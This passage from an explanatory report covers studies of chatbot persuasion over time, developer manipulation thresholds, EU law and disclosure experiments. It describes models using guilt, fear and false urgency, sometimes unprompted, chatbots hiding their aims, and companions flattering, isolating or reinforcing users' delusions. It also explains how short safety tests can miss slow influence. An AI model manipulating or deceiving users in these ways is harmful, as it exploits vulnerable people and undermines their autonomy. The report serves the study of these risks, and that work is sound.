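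A useful study could be smaller than this, though. Kalla's true effect could be zero, so researchers have no particular reason to design the next experiment around 0.034 SD. They could instead design it around the smallest effect that would worry them. If that was 0.10 SD, 470 people per group could be enough, provided that nobody dropped out and the earlier answers predicted the later ones that well.

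Larger samples also expose more people to whatever the chatbot does. If it would seriously harm one participant in a thousand, a group of 13,600 would include about 14 such people. In a pilot with 100 participants, there would be a 90% chance that no one was seriously harmed.

### What goes wrong over eight weeks

Paying participants is expensive. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people temporarily gave up AI and could each earn $22.25 for completing the surveys. At that rate, paying two groups of 4,100 would cost about $182,000, not including the cost of the chatbot, the staff or a longer study period.

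Attrition can be a bigger problem than cost. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of their participants over four weeks, but Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of theirs in two weeks. In a manipulation study, the people who noticed something wrong might be the first to leave. Those who stayed would then be easier to influence, and comparing them with the control group would exaggerate the chatbot's effect.

Participants can also use other chatbots during the study. Someone who hears a doubtful claim from the study's chatbot can check it with another, and the control group may be getting political advice from a different assistant. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services with a browser extension and offered a bonus for compliance. Still, about 19% of those who finished in the two-week group broke the rules at least once. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers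 relied on self-reports for other assistants used outside the browser.

A company can also update or retire a commercial model halfway through a trial, in which case people who join later talk to a different model from those who joined early. Researchers can avoid this by running an open model on their own servers, but by the time they publish, the public may be using much more capable models.

Companies hold the best records of what people actually do, and outside researchers usually have to ask users to share their data. Self-reports can mislead. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it considerably less than the control group did, but the researchers found no clear difference among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data.

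### What substitutes can establish

Researchers can reduce the ethical problem by using realistic methods with a harmless goal. The romance-baiting study ended with a request to install a harmless app, and Shen and colleagues used fictional everyday scenarios. Such studies can show whether repetition or warmth makes people more compliant, but not how many would hand over their savings, because people with little to lose have little reason to resist. Adding a real cost helps, as when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people give away part of their bonus, but no ethical study can make that cost very large.

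Researchers can avoid harming people by using simulated users. For example, they can have one model play a lonely user for a hundred sessions and see whether a companion chatbot starts to flatter, isolate or pressure it. These tests give good evidence of how the chatbot behaves, and researchers can repeat them cheaply whenever a company changes its model. But the tests don't show whether the tactics would work on a person. To trust a simulated user's change of mind after two months, researchers would have to compare it with changes in real people over the same period, and those data are missing.

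Real conversation logs, by contrast, show what happens when nobody is being paid to take part. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT is used so widely that this could still be a very large number of conversations. Researchers could use logs to measure how often a chatbot returns to the same suggestion and to find rare cases that no trial would recruit.

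Researchers can't tell from a company's chat logs what a user would have believed without the chatbot, or what the user did after closing the app. If the company gave a feature such as memory to a random selection of users first, the logs could be used to estimate the feature's effect by comparing users who had it with those who didn't. But if the company expected the feature to make people easier to influence, the consent problem would return.

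### Giving up AI for two weeks

An experiment that takes AI away from people is easier to justify than one that exposes them to manipulation. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a bonus of $80 or $5.71 for complying. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, which also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

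The effect is plausible but not very certain. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. More people completed the final survey in the 14-day group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%), perhaps because the larger bonus encouraged them to stay. A statistical correction for this difference in dropout gave similar results.

The trial didn't measure persuasion, but another one could use the same method to do so. If a popular assistant had been shifting its users' opinions, and the effect faded without regular use, people who gave up the assistant should drift back towards their earlier views. Influence that outlasted two weeks away from the chatbot would go undetected. Even a clear change in opinion would be hard to interpret, because people who stopped using AI also spent more time with other people, whose opinions could have influenced theirs.

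Withdrawal trials also miss people who aren't willing to stop using AI. Zhao and colleagues accepted only users who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent. Among participants, those with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, while daily time spent with AI made no detectable difference. The length of the habit may therefore matter, but people who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways.

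Zhao and colleagues expect this kind of trial to become more necessary as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks, because it will be harder to find a comparison group of people who haven't started using it.

### A stronger design that a committee might accept

A better experiment could give everyone the same number of conversations over eight weeks and randomly vary three features independently:

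- whether the chatbot argues for its assigned position in one session or in eight
- whether it remembers earlier sessions
- whether its manner is warm or businesslike

This makes eight groups. The people who hear only one argument would hear it in the final week, so that it is as recent as the last argument in the series of eight.

To keep the target harmless, the chatbot could favour one of two reputable charities. A computer would choose the favoured charity at random for each person, so neither charity would gain much overall. The chatbot would hide its preference but wouldn't invent facts. At the end, participants would divide £20 of their own earnings between themselves and the two charities. If the chatbot had no influence, the favoured charity would receive no more on average than the other, so the study wouldn't need a separate group that heard no argument.

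The design uses participants efficiently because everyone contributes to each comparison. If earlier answers explain 70% of the variation in opinion, the study could detect a 0.10 SD difference between one argument and eight with about 940 people in total. Testing whether warmth makes repetition more effective would take about four times as many, or 3,800, to detect a difference of the same size. Allowing for 20% attrition raises that to 4,700, about 50% more than Kalla recruited. Detecting an effect on donations would probably take a larger sample, since earlier answers are unlikely to predict donations as well as they predict opinion.

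The consent form would say that the chatbot may try to influence some choices and that the researchers will explain the details later. Participants could leave at any time and keep what they had earned. Someone outside the research team would check weekly for distress and very heavy use, following rules set in advance for removing a participant, offering support or stopping a whole group. The study would begin with people at low risk and admit lonelier people only if the early results were reassuring. These safeguards would reduce the danger but not remove it. Even if none of the first 300 participants came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred.

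At the end, researchers would show participants when and how the chatbot had tried to influence them, and let them change their donation. Anyone who had grown attached could keep talking for a while to a version that no longer tried to persuade them, so that they didn't lose the companion on the day they learned about the deception.

Full debriefing therefore conflicts with a late follow-up. If everyone learns the truth in week eight, a survey three months later measures how well the debriefing worked, not how long the influence would have lasted without it. The researchers could debrief a random half of the participants immediately and the other half after the follow-up. A committee might accept this when the influence is a slight preference for one good charity over another, because three more months of it would do participants very little harm. It should refuse the same delay for a belief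 about medicine or money, even though knowing how long the influence lasts would matter much more there.

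## What do developers' safety tests and regulations say about influence over time?

Developers usually decide whether to release a model before anyone could finish an eight-week trial of it, so they rely on much shorter tests. Google DeepMind sets a capability threshold for manipulation and uses single conversations to test whether a model reaches it. OpenAI sets no such threshold and relies mainly on monitoring after release. EU law can cover harm that builds up slowly, but proving it would require evidence that hardly exists yet.

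### From a test result to a safety claim

A developer can defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of it may be an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. For manipulation, the argument would run like this:

1. In an experiment, the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour by less than a set amount.
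2. The experimenters got the model to try as hard as it could.
3. The model therefore can't change people by more than that amount when the public uses it.
4. Influence below that amount can't cause severe harm.
5. The model is safe enough to release, as far as manipulation is concerned.

The argument has a gap at step 3, which applies a result about one conversation to public use, where people may have daily conversations for a year. To justify that step, the developer has to assume that repetition, memory and trust add little, which a single-session experiment can't test. In the earlier illustration, the same 10-point effect led to 42, 10 or 6 points after eight weekly conversations.

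A single-session test can overestimate or underestimate a model's influence over time. Suppose model A shifts opinion by 12 points in one conversation, but further conversations only restore the effect to 12. Model B shifts opinion by 4 points in the first conversation and adds another 4 in each weekly conversation after that, with 95% of the total remaining from one week to the next. After eight conversations, model B's effect is about 27 points and model A's is still 12, so a single-session test would rank the two models in the wrong order.

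A weak result in a single-session test also can't rule out influence that depends on a relationship, because participants have had no time to form one. A strong result doesn't prove lasting control either, since most of a shift in political opinion can disappear within months. A developer who forgot this might restrict a chatbot that is good at correcting false beliefs, mistakenly believing it had lasting control over people.

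### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. That wording could include months of use, but it doesn't specify a number of conversations or a length of time. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

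The framework includes a general form of the inability argument. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, DeepMind considers the risk acceptable because the model shouldn't have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a manipulation test of the model with 610 people in the UK, recruited online. Some talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a position and had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. The researchers compared the two groups' changes in opinion and their willingness to donate or sign a petition.

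On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did. The two models didn't differ significantly, and their results did not come near the alert threshold, an early-warning level that prompts further evaluation. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the manipulation threshold.

That seems reasonable for a single conversation, though the study could have missed a modest difference between the models. DeepMind reports 421 people in the manipulative condition. Even if that many had talked with each model, the margin of error on the difference in a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, could be about 7 percentage points. Matching an older model is reassuring about months of use only if the older model was safe over months, which this study didn't test.

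If Google DeepMind's researchers can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, they add safeguards as a precaution. This safety margin could in principle cover longer use, but it would have to be wide because the predictions for eight weeks varied so much.

In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model, partly because it expects the harm to unfold less quickly and society to be able to defend itself. This may refer to slow spread through a population rather than slow influence over one person. Either way, the short test seems at odds with this reasoning, because an experiment that ends within an hour can't reveal much about a harm that takes months.

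The threshold also covers only misuse that could cause large-scale harm, so a chatbot that gradually reinforced one user's delusion, with nobody directing it, wouldn't count. Google says it has other safety practices for risks outside the framework.

DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities, and it looks for these mainly after further training. But a company can add long-term memory to an app without retraining the model. This might make sustained influence much easier without prompting a new manipulation test.

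### Testing ten thousand people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's method in more detail and extends it to nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial opinion, then either had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side.

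The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency, with about half of the people who talked with it. With the rest, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could give up part of a £3 bonus to support a made-up campaign group. All of this took place in one sitting, followed by a debriefing.

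Compared with the cards, Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health. In the health studies, people who talked with Gemini when it had no instruction to manipulate were less likely to become surer of their initial view than people who read the cards. But the cards were also one-sided persuasion, and they were unusually effective in the health studies, so Gemini could be no more persuasive than the cards and still be quite persuasive about health choices.

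The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when the researchers had asked it to, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the two groups of participants often didn't differ significantly in how many changed their minds or acted. People tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that attacked other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, a stubborn participant may provoke more appeals to guilt.

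Developers therefore can't measure manipulation just by counting tactics in transcripts. The counts may be even less informative about long relationships, because an appeal to guilt that irritates a new user after five messages might work on someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months.

Akbulut and colleagues warn that results from one country or subject may not apply to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The same caution should apply to influence over time, and to the companionship, romance and mental-health uses that they list as untested. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. King says that DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test discussions of deeply held beliefs and will look next at audio,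 video, images and AI agents, but doesn't include longer contact in these plans.

### OpenAI's reliance on monitoring

In the trial version of its safety rules, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potentially severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025 and tracks three categories, which do not include persuasion.

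OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

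One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the company's terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than harms such as helping someone build a biological weapon. That is a good point about influence over months, but a weaker reason to set no limit on what a model can do in one conversation, which researchers have now measured in tens of thousands of people.

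OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which it describes mainly as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

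This avoids the faulty step in the inability argument, because OpenAI doesn't use a short test to claim that its models can't manipulate people. OpenAI also treats a one-time test of any capability as a lower bound on what might emerge in real use. That is sensible for hidden abilities but doesn't quite fit persuasion, because a single conversation can also overstate the lasting effect. And without a threshold, no test result on manipulation would trigger a decision to hold back a model.

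Monitoring has the advantage that it can follow real use for months. It is well suited to detecting influence operations, where many accounts may push the same message. But it might miss a chatbot that slowly gained influence over one lonely user, because that wouldn't look like a campaign.

OpenAI promises to update its risk reports for models covered by the EU's AI Act if a change in how a model is used or integrated into its products materially increases the risk. Adding memory or a companion persona could qualify, even if the model stayed the same.

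Some other developers assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, lists manipulation, weapons and cybersecurity as three potentially dangerous capabilities.

| Document | Threshold for manipulation | What the developer measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, framework | Exploratory level | Changes in beliefs and behaviour | "Over the course of interactions", no length given |
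| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro report | Applies the exploratory level | Opinion ratings, petitions, donations | One conversation |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | None | Persuasion handled elsewhere | – |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | None | Mainly misuse, through monitoring | After release, no length given |

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act focuses on harm rather than capability. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This condition doesn't depend on the number of conversations. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions harms that accumulate over time when discussing systems that exploit vulnerabilities.

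Cumulative influence can therefore fall under the ban, but this would be hard to prove because a regulator would need evidence that the system had caused the harm or was likely to. Even doctors who know the person have difficulty establishing this, as in the delusion cases, and ethics committees have good reason to refuse the long experiments that might provide evidence.

The ban is also poorly suited to cases where each person suffers only slight harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that many small harms could add up to a large one for society. They measured small effects partly for this reason and partly because inflicting significant harm on participants would be unethical.

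Companies that follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice assess large-scale risks from their models and publish a summary of how they do so. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its summary under the Code. In it, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Months of use by the same person would be an obvious condition to list whenever the reasoning relies on evidence from single conversations. But the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to testing influence over such a period.

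Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking with an AI. Like the models, this safeguard has mostly been evaluated in short tests, and it did badly in one of them.

### Do warnings keep working?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. All participants talked for two to six turns with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide its aim. One group received no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and the third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

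| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. It probably told them nothing new, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI. Revealing the instructions cut the shift roughly in half. It also made people argue back more and judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. Some of the reduction may have come from people who, after reading about the chatbot's plan, didn't want to admit that it had changed their minds.

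A warning can also help protect people against persuasion without revealing the AI's specific aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be told to persuade or manipulate people and may present information selectively. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics, and another group also learned which side it would take.

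Across both experiments, warnings reduced opinion change by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Naming the chatbot's side had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. General trust in AI didn't clearly fall, so people seem to have become warier of this kind of persuasion without rejecting AI. The work hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

The general warning's success matters because a dishonest company could lie about its chatbot's purpose. But participants read the warning just before a political conversation. In everyday use, someone might read it once and then have hundreds of chats about recipes and work before politics came up. Warnings may also be less effective against arguments about facts. In the conspiracy-belief experiments, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no clear effect.

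Neither study shows how long the protection lasts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their disclosure may become less effective as users get used to it. The earlier formula can illustrate how much this could matter. Under its least cautious assumption, that every conversation adds the same 10 points, the total after eight weeks was 42 points with no warning. A warning that always halved the effect would reduce this to 21, but one that halved the first effect and then lost half its remaining power every week would reduce it only to 39.

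People might also forget the warning sooner than the argument, as in the sleeper effect. But both experiments required a minimum number of exchanges, whereas outside a study, someone who learned what a chatbot had been told to do could stop using it for good.
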